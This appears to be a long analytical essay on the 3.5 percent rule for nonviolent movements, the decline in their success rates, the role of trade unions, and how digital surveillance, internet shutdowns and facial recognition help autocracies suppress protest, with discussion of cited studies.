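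If Brunei was coded as violent, it is not an exception to a rule about nonviolent movements. It would still contradict the broader version that Chenoweth gave in 2021, which covers battles as well as demonstrations, and the statement in the 2013 talk that every campaign above the threshold was nonviolent. Adding one failure to the original ten successes gives a failure rate of 9 percent, and adding two gives 17 percent. The true failure rate is somewhat lower, because newer successes such as Sudan's 2019 uprising have also passed the threshold.

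Both exceptions come from very small states whose rulers had a powerful foreign protector. In Brunei, 3.5 percent of the population was fewer than 3,000 people. A movement can gather that share far more easily where most people live near the capital, so reaching it may take much less organisation in a small state than in a large one.

### Large crowds as a symptom of weakness

Commons Library gives three reasons why a crowd of this size might bring a government down. It disrupts the economy and hurts the elite. It shows that the public sympathises with the movement, which draws more people in. It also persuades insiders that the movement has reached a critical mass, so they defect while they still can. All three reasons are plausible. They imply that larger crowds are more likely to succeed, which matches the data, but none implies that the success rate jumps at 3.5 percent or any other number.

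Large protests may also be a result of a government's weakness, as well as a cause of it. *The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) raises the question of when so many people would be able to protest peacefully in the first place. One answer is that they can do so when the government is already losing control. Chenoweth's own talk includes an example of how this could happen. If invited to a demonstration at eight in a repressive country, Chenoweth would look out of the window at half past eight, stay in if six people had gathered and perhaps join if there were 6,000. People who think like this also respond to other signs that protest has become safer, such as police holding back or ministers resigning, so the largest crowd gathers after the ruler has begun to lose power.

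El Salvador followed roughly that order, since most of the cabinet had turned against Martínez before the large crowd gathered. In eastern Europe in 1989, people had watched neighbouring governments give way before they went into the streets. In such cases a crowd may still bring down a government that would otherwise have recovered. But part of the association between size and success must come from the government weakness that allowed crowds to grow large, and a movement facing a confident government can't gain that advantage by recruiting more people.

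Organisation also makes it hard to isolate the effect of crowd size. Chenoweth writes that momentum, strategic leadership and the ability to keep going are probably as important as numbers, and that a movement often needs them before it can reach 3.5 percent. A group with these advantages would do well at any size. A researcher would need to compare movements of different sizes that were equally well organised and faced equally shaky governments, and ten or so cases are far too few for that.

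Most successful nonviolent movements never reached the threshold, as the 2020 paper reports. The first version of NAVCO contains a little over 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which about 55 succeeded. At most ten of the successful campaigns were above 3.5 percent, so at least four in five were below it. These include the campaign that removed Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000 and Madagascar's pro-democracy movement of 2002. The Center for American Progress overstates the point when it counts more than 300 instances of transformative change at or below 3.5 percent, because NAVCO's 323 campaigns include all the armed ones and all the failures.

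Sharp's theory predicts that movements can win with less than 3.5 percent participation, since it holds that a group's leverage depends on how much the ruler needs its members. A head count gives a railway engineer and a pensioner the same weight. According to Harvard Magazine, newer research by Chenoweth, Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking found that movements targeting particular groups of the ruler's supporters can set off a cascade of defections even when very few people take part.

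### What happens when movements aim for it

The 3.5 percent figure could stop working as a measure once organisers start aiming for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. For example, a school's exam results may be a good guide to its teaching until its budget depends on them and teachers begin to drill pupils for the exam. Nobody in the campaigns that produced the 3.5 percent figure was trying to reach it, because nobody had heard of it. Organisers drew a large crowd by building alliances, training people and winning over the undecided, so the size of the crowd was a sign that they had done all this.

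Chenoweth accepts the point and writes that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once people consciously try to reach the threshold, especially if they skip the groundwork. Most of the original campaigns also took place before the internet made it easy to call a crowd together. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights group that takes Chenoweth's work seriously, warns its members against dismissing 96.5 percent of the public while looking for the 3.5 percent who will act. It notes that peak mobilisation was simply easier to measure than passive support.

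Even without deliberate targeting, an old threshold may not carry over to new conditions. *Only a moment in time* (Dahl and colleagues, 2026) finds that the effect of mass mobilisation on transitions to democracy has changed over time. The paper studies democratisation rather than the removal of rulers, but its result weakens the assumption behind any fixed threshold that a crowd of a given size has the same effect now as it did in 1989.

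### Extinction Rebellion and goals other than removing a government

The climate movement Extinction Rebellion, which launched in Britain in November 2018, built much of its strategy on the rule. It stated on its American website that if 3.5 percent of the population of any country engaged in sustained resistance, governments would inevitably concede or collapse. Its New York branch captioned a video "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Some in the movement also came to cite lower figures. Speakers' notes for its standard public lecture put the requirement at 1 to 3 percent, and the co-founder Gail Bradbrook told an interviewer that it was between 1 and 3.4 percent, although some campaigns in the data with participation in that range failed.

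Matthews, a researcher who belongs to the movement in New Zealand, collected these statements and considers them a misuse of the research. He mainly objects to applying the research in a different setting. The first version of NAVCO contains no nonviolent campaigns from the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy, and none that sought a new climate policy from an elected parliament. When asked in a 2016 radio interview whether the success rates applied to causes such as opposing a war or winning rights, Chenoweth answered that "we don't know yet".

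There are good reasons to expect a difference between autocracies and democracies. Matthews argues that an autocrat has few ways to respond to a mass movement other than repression, which may backfire, while an elected government has many. It can adopt some of the demands, offer the leaders a role, or steer the dispute into consultations and committees. A demonstration also reveals less in a democracy. Where elections are fake and answering polls is unsafe, it may be the first proof of how many people oppose the ruler. An elected government already knows roughly how many people oppose it, and it can survive the anger of 3.5 percent of the population if it expects a majority at the next vote.

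On 27 September 2019, an estimated 170,000 people in New Zealand, almost exactly 3.5 percent of the population, joined a climate strike. Greenpeace's New Zealand branch announced that this was "enough to change our world". The strike came close to a direct test of the rule, but the strikers had no single goal whose achievement within a year would count as success, so the rule can't be used to judge Greenpeace's claim. The closest thing to a proper test would use a dataset that includes campaigns for reform, such as Chenoweth and Kang's.

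Rupert Read, a spokesman for Extinction Rebellion, raised the strongest doubt from inside the movement in a speech to its Sheffield group in December 2019. He pointed out that the campaigns that passed 3.5 percent had never set out to reach it. They had tried to speak to most of their country, and the high turnout resulted from doing that well. Matthews concludes from the same evidence that climate activists should keep other methods open, such as blockades of coal mines and ordinary lobbying, instead of relying entirely on mass disruption in capital cities. The NAVCO data can't show that those methods work better, but it gives no reason to abandon them.

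### The American revival of 2025 and 2026

The number drew renewed attention in the United States after Donald Trump began a second term in January 2025. Organisers often said "We're trying to reach 3.5 percent" before large demonstrations, according to The New Arab's *Why are anti-Trump protesters talking about 'the 3.5 percent rule'?* The group 50501, which helped to organise the Hands Off protests of April 2025, cited history to claim that transformative change was "inevitable" at that level of sustained participation.

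The largest crowds came to the No Kings protests, each held in many cities on a single day. Data journalists who pooled local counts estimated that four to six million people took part in June 2025, or 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the US population. Organisers put the October turnout at nearly seven million, or about 2 percent. That was among the largest turnouts in American history, but about five million people short of the threshold.

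Even with 12 million participants, the protests would have fallen outside the evidence for the rule. Their organisers mostly wanted to restrain an elected president, which would not count as a maximalist campaign in NAVCO. Convergence expects that passing the mark at the next protest would not automatically change anything, and that the result would depend on who took part and what leverage they had.

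Chenoweth's recent work on the American protests looks at other measures. Chenoweth and colleagues at the Crowd Counting Consortium, which has recorded protests in the United States since 2017, published *Will historic protests against ICE shape the midterms?* (2026) the day before the November elections. They note that pro-immigrant protests in March 2026 reached over 30 percent of American counties, including many that Trump had won, and that these counties are home to 80 percent of the population. They expect such protests to work mainly through elections, and cite earlier studies that link protest to voting in the 2010 and 2018 midterms. This requires a government that can lose an election and will leave office if it does, and most of the campaigns in NAVCO did not face one.

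## The view that movements have weakened themselves

In the 2020 essay that reported the fall in success rates, Chenoweth blamed changes in the movements more than changes in their opponents. Chenoweth considered three outside causes: regimes had become more entrenched, governments had learned to handle unarmed uprisings, and the United States had stopped promoting democracy abroad. The first relies on hindsight, since observers tend to call a regime immovable until a movement topples it and then decide that it was weak all along, as they did with Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan, which fell in 2019. The third gives the United States too much credit, since it had helped to install autocrats in Iran and Chile. Chenoweth allowed that governments might have become better at suppressing protest, but found four changes in the movements more convincing.

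### Smaller crowds, faster marches and more violence

Campaigns have become smaller. In the 1980s, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2 percent of the population at its peak. That average rose to 2.7 percent in the 1990s, began to fall in the 2000s, and has been 1.3 percent since 2010. In a country of 50 million people, the drop from 2.7 to 1.3 percent means 650,000 participants instead of 1.35 million. Enormous recent crowds, such as those in Venezuela in 2017 and 2019, were exceptions. Larger campaigns win more often, so this change alone should lower the success rate.

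Chenoweth also thinks movements rely too much on demonstrations and neglect strikes and mass disobedience, and links this to a third change, the use of social media to organise. Most people think of a march when they think of protest, and a march is the easiest thing to arrange online at short notice.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave the fullest account of the problem in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017). Before the internet, organisers needed months to fill a square, and in that time they got to know one another and practised making decisions together. Social media can now gather an equally large crowd within days, before any such organisation exists. If the government then offers talks or clears the square, nobody has the authority to negotiate or to change tactics. Chenoweth, citing Tufekci in the interview with Nicholasen, called numbers necessary but insufficient, and worried that people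 who see huge crowds achieve nothing will wrongly conclude that mass action doesn't work.

The fourth change is the spread of violent flanks. Between 30 and 35 percent of nonviolent movements had one from the 1970s until 2010, and more than half did in the 2010s. Chenoweth argues that street fighting brings indiscriminate repression on the movement and makes it harder to present the victims as innocent, so repression is less likely to backfire. In an interview for The Nation's *How to Topple a Dictator*, Chenoweth also cited Omar Wasow's research on American protests in the 1960s. Wasow found that white people living near nonviolent protests became more likely to vote Democratic and those near violent ones became less likely to, and that this probably tipped the 1968 election to Richard Nixon. That result concerns voters in a democracy, so it is only indirect evidence about campaigns to remove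 a dictator.

### Why a strike presses a ruler differently from a march

A ruler who already knows how many people oppose him, or doesn't care, can wait for marchers to go home. A strike does him more damage each day it lasts, because goods stop moving and revenue stops coming in. It also hurts the businesses that support him. Cebul (2025) notes in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* that this can divide a government from its corporate backers.

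The two methods also expose people to different risks. A march gathers its participants in one place, where police can surround them. A strike can keep them at home, as in San Salvador in 1944. Soldiers who drag strikers out of their houses still have to make them work. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike to demand that the government close the border with mainland China to keep out the coronavirus. The government shut all but three border checkpoints.

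Strikes can reach some of a ruler's supporters who are beyond the reach of marches. Chenoweth told The Nation that Black South Africans had no realistic hope of winning over the apartheid government's security forces, and that trying would have been very dangerous. Instead, they put economic pressure on white business owners, who eventually withdrew their support from apartheid.

However, strikes are much harder to organise. Strikers lose their wages, and their employers know who is missing. Few people will take that risk unless they trust their colleagues to do the same and have some way to get through the weeks without pay. An online call to protest usually provides neither the trust nor the support that a trade union can. For a strike to succeed, the ruler must also need the strikers' work, as Sharp's theory implies.

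### The evidence on organised labour

If movements lose because they lack organisation and economic leverage, campaigns backed by trade unions should do better than others. Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2018), in *Striking it Free?*, tested this with new data on which civil resistance campaigns national trade unions had joined. They expected unions to give campaigns leverage, because the state partly depends on union members' work, and to help campaigns survive repression, because a national federation with strong local branches is hard to destroy. Campaigns with union participation were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. Larger campaigns were also more likely to succeed in the short term, but size had no robust link with avoiding failure or with later democracy.

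Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social group dominated each major protest movement against a regime in about 150 countries between 1900 and 2006, as they describe in an article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to bring democracy. The evidence for urban middle-class movements was weaker, and peasant movements rarely led to democratic reform.

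*Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy* (Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite, 2022) examines maximalist campaigns in Africa from 1990 to 2015. It groups trade unions with religious and professional bodies, because all three grow out of everyday relationships and none exists to win office. Where more of these organisations took part, countries were more democratic two to three years later. Participation by political parties had a much weaker effect, and in some models a negative one. Organisations such as unions can also matter after a ruler falls. Tunisia's main union federation, which helped to mobilise the 2011 uprising, called general strikes in 2013 when political assassinations threatened to end the transition to democracy.

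These studies don't prove that unions cause victories. Union leaders, like ordinary protesters, may wait to join until a ruler looks weak, and independent unions are more likely to exist where the government is already less repressive. Pinckney and colleagues found that older organisations, and those independent of the state and opposition parties, had the strongest link with democracy. This supports a causal effect a little, because an organisation's age can't be a result of the campaign going well, but an old union can still wait to join until the ruler looks weak.

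A union can also participate without striking. Pinckney and Trilling come closer to testing tactics in *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (2025), which uses a random sample of periods in which democracies were eroding. They found that noncooperation by members of a pillar of support was particularly successful, and that activists won those people over most effectively through quiet diplomacy and relationship building. Neither method requires a large crowd, which fits Chenoweth's complaint about demonstrations.

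Ahlquist and Ntounias (2026), in *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”*, are much less hopeful about unions today. They reviewed eleven cases since 2000 in which elected governments undermined democracy, and found none in which existing unions were key players in the resistance. In Poland, unions became a core part of the coalition supporting the government. They argue that many unions now depend on legal privileges won when they were stronger, which gives them a reason to cooperate with a government that can take those privileges away. Unions in some countries can still act quickly. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions worked with political parties and civic groups within hours to mobilise a general strike, and the president's attempt to impose martial law failed.

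The decline of unions also shifts blame for the shortage of strikes away from movements. In the United States, the unionized share of private-sector workers has fallen from about 35 percent in the mid-twentieth century to under 6 percent. Days lost to strikes have dropped across the rich countries since the 1990s, partly because governments have restricted unions more tightly. The Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, reports that union membership has fallen over two decades in every region that the International Labour Organization measures except South America. A movement that marched in 2015 instead of striking may have had no union able to call a strike. In that case, Chenoweth could be right about what movements lack but wrong to treat it as their own doing.

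### The innovation gap

Race Maksimovic and Raqib described a related explanation in October 2026, an "innovation gap" in which movements adapt more slowly than governments. They accept that surveillance and disinformation have transformed the conditions in which movements operate, but think that people who therefore call nonviolent action outdated have mistaken the symptoms for the cause. They believe the technique itself still works and that the remedy is to improve it.

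Some evidence suggests that better tactics help. *Dilemma Actions Boost Nonviolent Campaign Success* (2022), a paper on the website of the activist-training group CANVAS, associates dilemma actions with an 11 to 16 percent increase in campaign success. These actions are designed so that a government loses support whether it represses them or lets them go ahead. Skilled organisers probably use them more often and do other things well too, so the actions themselves may account for only part of the increase.

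People who work in movements also think movements could do better. The Ash Center's *Countering Autocratization* describes a 2025 summit at which 36 activists, scholars and donor representatives from 21 countries sorted through 126 possible sources of authoritarian resilience. They agreed on five priorities, listing divisions among democratic groups first and "tactical stagnation" second. But activists have good reason to focus on what they can change, so their priorities are a poor guide to what caused the decline.

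The innovation gap also overlaps with the repression theory, because the gap could widen either because movements slow down or because governments speed up. If movements were inventing new methods as quickly as they did in the 1980s and only governments had become faster, it would be odd to say that movements had weakened themselves. To find out whether movements have slowed down, researchers would need to measure innovation separately from success, for instance by counting how many methods each campaign used and how many of them were new to the country.

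### Smaller crowds as a result of repression

The biggest problem with Chenoweth's 2020 account is that repression could have caused the changes it describes. A 2022 analysis in Waging Nonviolence, a news site about movements, explains how repression could lower participation. Governments can use chat histories, location data, photographs and lists of friends to identify dissidents and punish them before they mobilise. Fewer people then dare to take part, and the movement looks as if it failed to recruit. In that case, surveillance leads to defeat by lowering participation, so surveillance and low participation are not competing explanations.

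This can make statistical tests misleading. If surveillance works mainly by keeping crowds small, comparing campaigns of equal size leaves out most of its effect. A researcher who made that comparison might find that campaigns under heavy surveillance win about as often as others, and wrongly conclude that surveillance doesn't matter.

The timing is evidence against surveillance as the whole explanation. Average participation began to fall in the 2000s, and Cebul writes that digital technology at first helped activists because governments were unprepared for it. More campaigns also began in the 2010s than in any earlier decade on record, so if surveillance was responsible for the decline, it must mostly have made campaigns smaller rather than prevented them.

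Participation could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to repression or poor organising. Many of the rulers now eroding democracy are popular. Cebul's example is Kais Saied, who won over 70 percent of the vote in Tunisia's 2019 presidential election and had wide public support when he suspended parliament two years later. A movement against such a ruler has fewer people to recruit, however good its organisers are.

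The average could even have fallen without any movement becoming smaller. Suppose there had been 40 nonviolent campaigns in the 1990s, with the recorded average of 2.7 percent, and that 40 equally large ones began in the 2010s. Add 56 small campaigns averaging 0.3 percent, to reach the 96 that actually began in that decade. The average for all 96 is

(40 × 2.7 + 56 × 0.3) / 96 = 1.3 percent,

which is exactly the recorded figure. The 40 and the 0.3 are invented, but they show that the average alone can't distinguish shrinking movements from a larger number of small ones. The distribution of campaign sizes in each decade would help to settle this.

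Holmberg made the most direct test of the decline so far, comparing campaigns from 1945 to 1999 with those from 2000 to 2013. He found that mobilisation had fallen and that campaigns had become less successful at using leverage over their opponents. This agrees with part of Chenoweth's account, but it doesn't show why mobilisation fell. Holmberg also had no suitable data on campaigns' methods or their use of social media, so he could not test two of the four changes. His data stop just as the steepest part of the decline begins.

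### Who starts the violence

Governments sometimes create violent flanks. Chenoweth told The Nation that governments plant plainclothes police and agents provocateurs in movements to provoke undisciplined behaviour. Repression alone can have the same effect, because desperate people become more willing to listen to militants. Discipline also tends to break down when a government makes concessions partway through a campaign, since moderates may accept them while hard-liners leave and turn to violence. A rise in violent flanks could therefore mean that movements have become less disciplined, or that governments have become better at provoking and dividing them.

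The spread of violent flanks can explain only a modest part of the decline, whoever starts the violence. If the share of campaigns with a violent flank rose by 20 percentage points, and these campaigns succeeded 30 points less often than others, the overall success rate would fall by 0.20 × 30 = 6 points, about a fifth of the drop from 65 to 34 percent. Even if every campaign with a violent flank failed and every other campaign succeeded, the rise in violent flanks would account for only 20 of the 31 points.

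The effects of online organising are similarly hard to separate from those of repression. Chenoweth told Nicholasen about a 2011 case in Sudan in which someone in the security services allegedly created a fake Facebook event for an uprising. About 17,000 people signed up. Security forces arrested some of those who came, and tortured some for their passwords to find others. The trap depended both on a government willing to set it and on people answering a call to protest without knowing who had made it. A movement whose members knew their organisers would have been harder to deceive.

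### Data that could separate the two explanations

The two views imply different outcomes for well-organised movements. If movements lost because they neglected organisation and strikes, those that still had strong unions and varied tactics should have won about as often in the 2010s as similar movements did in the 1990s. If governments became better at repression, even these movements should have won less often. Comparing them requires a record of each campaign's organisations and methods that covers both decades. Pinckney and colleagues have recorded the organisations involved in African campaigns up to 2015.

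To judge whether surveillance has reduced participation, researchers would need to know how much of it a government had before each campaign began, because governments also buy equipment in response to protest. The best evidence would come from comparing cities in one country that received the equipment at different times for reasons unrelated to unrest, such as supplier delays. If crowds shrank first where the equipment came first, surveillance would be the likely cause. Crowd counts can't show why people stayed at home, but surveys could ask sympathisers who did so whether they were afraid, doubted that protest would work, or had never heard from an organiser.

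Answering the question about violent flanks requires dated records of individual events. If arrests and beatings usually came before the first stone-throwing, repression probably helped to cause it. Identifying provocateurs is harder, and often has to wait for a trial or until police archives open after a regime falls.

### Chenoweth's change of emphasis

By 2025 Chenoweth was attributing more of the decline in success rates to governments. In *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, a talk at Columbia University, Chenoweth (2025) pointed out that success rates had fallen for armed movements as well as unarmed ones. Chenoweth and Sooyeon Kang had also found, in forthcoming research, that reform movements, such as labour and environmental campaigns, were losing more often. Chenoweth inferred that something global was affecting every kind of mass mobilisation, and that the movements' opponents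 "have become better at defeating them in general". The inference is reasonable, because overuse of marches and social media can hardly explain why armed movements are also losing more often.

This was a change of emphasis rather than a reversal. Chenoweth blamed "smart repression" in the interview with Nicholasen, before the 2020 essay, and the Ash Center still says Chenoweth believes movements rely too heavily on street protest and digital organising. The shift is clearest in the treatment of violence. In 2020 Chenoweth listed violent flanks among the changes in movements, while noting that governments often provoke them. In the 2025 talk, Chenoweth's list of methods rulers use to divide their opponents included infiltration that provokes indiscipline.

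## The view that surveillance and smarter repression tipped the balance

Governments may have become better at defeating movements by learning to avoid the kind of backfire that followed the policeman's shot in San Salvador in 1944. In the interview with Nicholasen, Chenoweth blamed recent defeats on "smart repression", meaning methods that weaken a movement without giving the public a victim to rally around.

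### Repression that avoids backfire

Besides provoking violence, infiltrators can report a movement's plans and spread distrust among its members. Governments can also harass people through the law. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, cite Singapore, whose government used defamation suits to bankrupt its opponents. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, describe how Chinese officials used health codes, the phone passes that controlled movement during the pandemic, to stop people from travelling to withdraw money from their bank accounts. A lawsuit or a rejected travel pass looks like ordinary administration, so it gives bystanders little reason to get angry.

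Autocracies also learn from one another. By 2020 China was running seminars for foreign officials on digital control, and the Chinese company Huawei had installed surveillance technology in more than a dozen authoritarian countries. Private Israeli companies had reportedly sold spying software to several others, including Bahrain and Kazakhstan. Unrest inside China may also have helped spread surveillance technology abroad. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese facial-recognition companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest.

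The strongest argument that technology changed the contest is that it helps police identify organisers. Arresting a few organisers is less likely to backfire than beating a crowd, but the police must know whom to arrest. East Germany found out by using about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to one estimate that Frantz and colleagues cite. Most dictatorships could never recruit, train and trust that many people. They often had to choose between leaving organisers alone and repressing people more or less at random, which angers those who had stayed neutral. Cameras, phone records and software that searches them can now supply much of the same information with far fewer staff. This would make rulers less dependent on informers and let them avoid the indiscriminate violence that used to bring movements new members.

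### Before, during and after a protest

Surveillance can help a government disrupt a movement before anyone gathers. China's Golden Shield Project, which the police ministry proposed in 1998, connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. According to Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, when a petitioner on a police blacklist books a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who send officers to stop the trip. In Egypt, the government planted software on dissidents' phones to read their email, follow their movements and see whom they had contacted. According to press reports, it arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result. Such arrests can weaken a movement more than their number suggests, because more cautious people will join a protest only after a few committed people have started it.

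Once people are in the streets, a government can shut down the internet, which makes it harder for protesters to coordinate and stops them from sending out pictures. Where a few companies control the connection to the outside world, a shutdown takes little skill. In 2011 Syria depended mainly on one state-owned provider, and Iran's connection still runs through two organisations. Iran cut nearly all access for a week in November 2019 while its forces put down protests across the country.

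Shutdowns deprive the police of information, because people who are offline reveal nothing about themselves. Anita Gohdes (2020), a political scientist who studied Syria's civil war, argues in *Repression Technology* that cutting internet access hampers the opposition but also makes it harder for the government to pick out its targets. She used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings by the regime into targeted and untargeted ones. A larger share of the killings was targeted where the government left the internet on than where it slowed or cut access.

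The pattern fits the idea that surveillance guides violence, but doesn't prove it. The Syrian government chose when to cut the internet, and may have done so because it had already planned an offensive that would kill people indiscriminately. In a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief, Gohdes reports that large disruptions coincided with such offensives. She also reports that digital surveillance mattered less where the regime had informers on the ground, which supports the idea that informers and digital surveillance are substitutes.

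In an article on Syria's blackouts, Gohdes estimated how many deaths went unrecorded and found no systematic increase on days without internet, although governments are often said to cut it to hide massacres. Either the regime had another purpose or the concealment failed. She thinks Iran's 2019 shutdown, however, was partly meant to conceal what the security forces were doing. One reason for governments to keep shutdowns short is that they anger people who had no interest in politics until their phones stopped working, a risk that the blog abuaardvark mentions in its review of Gohdes's book.

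After a protest, police can use camera footage and phone records to identify participants and arrest them one at a time, away from any crowd. This process is getting quicker. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, counts 700 million surveillance cameras in China, one for every two people, and explains that language models can help police search hundreds of thousands of them for someone in a green hoodie. He also imagines that an officer might soon tell an AI system to prevent a repeat of a demonstration, and that the system would identify everyone present, bar them from public transport for two days and warn their friends to avoid them. That scenario is hypothetical, but in March 2025 the computer company Lenovo introduced city-management software, starting with two Chinese cities, that can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, though people still approve the most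 important ones.

The prospect of being recognised may also keep people at home next time.

### Arrests in place of welfare

A ruler who can't tell radicals from mildly discontented moderates has reason to give everyone benefits in return for support, which political scientists call co-optation. Xu argues that universal welfare is the cheaper form of co-optation when the ruler lacks this information. It doesn't win over radicals, but it satisfies the moderates they need for a mass protest. Once surveillance shows who the radicals are, arresting them costs less than keeping everyone content.

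Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the fact that the Golden Shield reached some places earlier than others. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in counties that had the system with the change over the same years in counties that did not. Around 40 prefectures, the administrative level above counties, had finished the first phase by 2005. Their county governments then spent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Xu estimates the increase at 3.6 percent with one main method and 11.6 percent with the other, and treats these as lower and upper bounds. These figures exclude the cost of the surveillance system itself.

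The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. These counties each detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, or roughly 63 more across all 660. The average for all counties was 0.13, so this nearly doubled a very low rate. The figures come from a list compiled from human-rights groups' records, which certainly misses many prisoners.

Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system. This shortfall was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending, so extra policing can't explain all of it. Xu's explanation, that officials no longer needed to be as generous, fits the figures well. By this account, a government that can find its opponents has less need to keep everyone else satisfied, so it depends less on the people it rules.

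The ministry did not choose the pilot counties at random, although Xu found that earlier political arrests did not predict which ones it chose. By 2017 the gap in prisoners between pilot and other counties had closed. Xu suggests that the police might have already arrested most dissidents, or dissidents might have learned to hide. The two explanations would mean very different things for a movement, but the data are consistent with both.

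More information doesn't necessarily make a government less violent. Xu expects preventive arrests to reduce the need for bloody crackdowns later. Frantz and colleagues found that when dictatorships increased their digital repression, torture and political killings rose too. They conclude that digital tools complement violence instead of replacing it, since a government that knows whom to hurt risks less backlash. Both views could be right if the violence falls on fewer people and out of public sight. But Frantz and colleagues' measure of violence covers torture and killings of every kind, so it can't show whether that happened.

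### Evidence that the tools reduce protest

Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a wave of repression that uses surveillance, internet blocking and disinformation to "keep mass demonstrations at bay". In *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices*, he also presents these tools as a way for autocrats to stay in power. People who hold this view often treat three claims as one: that the tools reduce protest, that they keep regimes in power longer, and that they caused the fall in movements' success after 2010. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a government could prevent hundreds of local protests and still fall to one national uprising.

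The claim about protest has the best support. Frantz and colleagues examined dictatorships between 2001 and 2017, using expert ratings of six practices, including internet filtering, social media monitoring and shutdowns. They combined the ratings into one index and mainly compared each regime with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between countries such as China and Zimbabwe. They used the previous year's rating because a successful uprising can change how much a country censors.

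In a typical year, a dictatorship had a 58 percent chance of at least one protest with 50 or more people. A one-unit rise on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered that chance by 4 to 6 percentage points. It also lowered the number of protests by roughly 6 to 10 percent on the scale Frantz and colleagues used.

The effect is modest, and it may not come from digital tools alone. A government that tightens censorship often arrests more people and bans more meetings in the same year. Frantz and colleagues left violent repression out of their main models because they think digital repression helps to cause it. Their estimate may therefore include the effect of a general crackdown. The six practices also rise and fall together so closely that researchers can't use the index to tell whether surveillance matters more than shutdowns. But governments probably tighten control when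 they expect trouble, which would make the tools look less effective than they are.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with this last problem. Chinese police buy facial-recognition software in response to unrest. In the study's data, a rise of one standard deviation in a prefecture's unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition seem to cause protest.

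To get around this, they used the weather. Some conditions make unrest more likely, particularly on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and no official controls them. Beraja and colleagues collected 9,267 incidents from news reports between 2014 and 2020 and asked whether favourable weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose police already had more facial recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations, their main estimate is

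effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police stock of facial recognition).

The effect was 0.92 in prefectures with an average stock of the software and 0.69, or a quarter less, in those one standard deviation above the average. The reduction was at least half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, but cameras without the software made no clear difference.

Two further checks support the view that the software was responsible. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police did not reduce the effect of the weather, so the result doesn't simply reflect richer or better-run local governments. Taking police hiring into account barely changed the estimate. Police forces hired fewer people the year after they bought the software, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

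This is the nearest thing to causal evidence on the subject, but only the weather is random, and prefectures that bought more facial recognition may have differed in some way that the checks missed. The main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, or at 5 percent after an adjustment for population. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott, although the results were similar for each type. None of this concerns a campaign to remove the government, and Beraja and colleagues caution that they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

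### When surveillance provokes resistance

Surveillance could also increase protest if people resent it enough. Chen and Zhan ran two online survey experiments in China in March and April 2023, with 1,049 and 1,084 usable responses. They told everyone about the benefits of surveillance, such as catching criminals and controlling the pandemic. They also told some, but not all, respondents that the state collects data on citizens' daily lives, that it uses the data against people it considers a threat, or both. Everyone then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

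| Kind of surveillance | Average support (1 to 4) | Fall after learning of both uses |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | about 3.35 | 4% |
| Cameras in residential areas | about 3.30 | 5.4% |
| Tracking a phone's location | about 2.7 | 11.6% |
| Analysing how a person uses a phone | about 2.2 | 12.6% |

Chen and Zhan describe a "resistance threshold" between cameras, which most respondents accept, and phone monitoring, which many reject. They gave information about political uses to randomly chosen respondents, so they can show that learning about these uses lowers support. But "resistance" is too strong a word, because respondents' support changed by at most about a third of a point on a four-point scale, and opposing a policy in an anonymous survey carries none of the risk of opposing it in the street. Most respondents were internet users under 40, so older and rural people may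 think differently.

The results are more useful for explaining why governments hide their political uses of surveillance. If people object mainly when they learn that the state uses their data against dissidents, a government can keep most of the benefit of surveillance by keeping that use secret. Most respondents still supported street cameras even after learning of both political uses, which gives governments another advantage.

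Deterrence may also weaken with time. In *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, Chen and Zhan argue that constant monitoring gets people to follow everyday rules by making them watch themselves and one another. But the effect fades, they argue, as people get used to the monitoring and reassess the risk. If political deterrence fades in the same way, surveillance would have to lead to occasional arrests to keep deterring protest.

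### Evidence that the tools prolong regimes

Weber writes that research has shown regimes relying on digital repression last longer, but he gives no source. Frantz and colleagues did find such a link when they compared different dictatorships. A score one unit higher on their index went with a yearly risk of collapse 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7 percent. Over ten years, this would reduce a regime's chance of falling from 31 percent (1 − 0.963^10) to 22 percent (1 − 0.976^10).

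The link disappears when each regime is compared with itself over time. Dictatorships that increased their digital repression did not become noticeably less likely to fall. Even the difference between regimes is not statistically significant under some of the other methods Frantz and colleagues tried. The most likely explanation is that secure, well-funded governments, such as those of China and Saudi Arabia, both last longer and censor more. But only 41 regimes collapsed in those years, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

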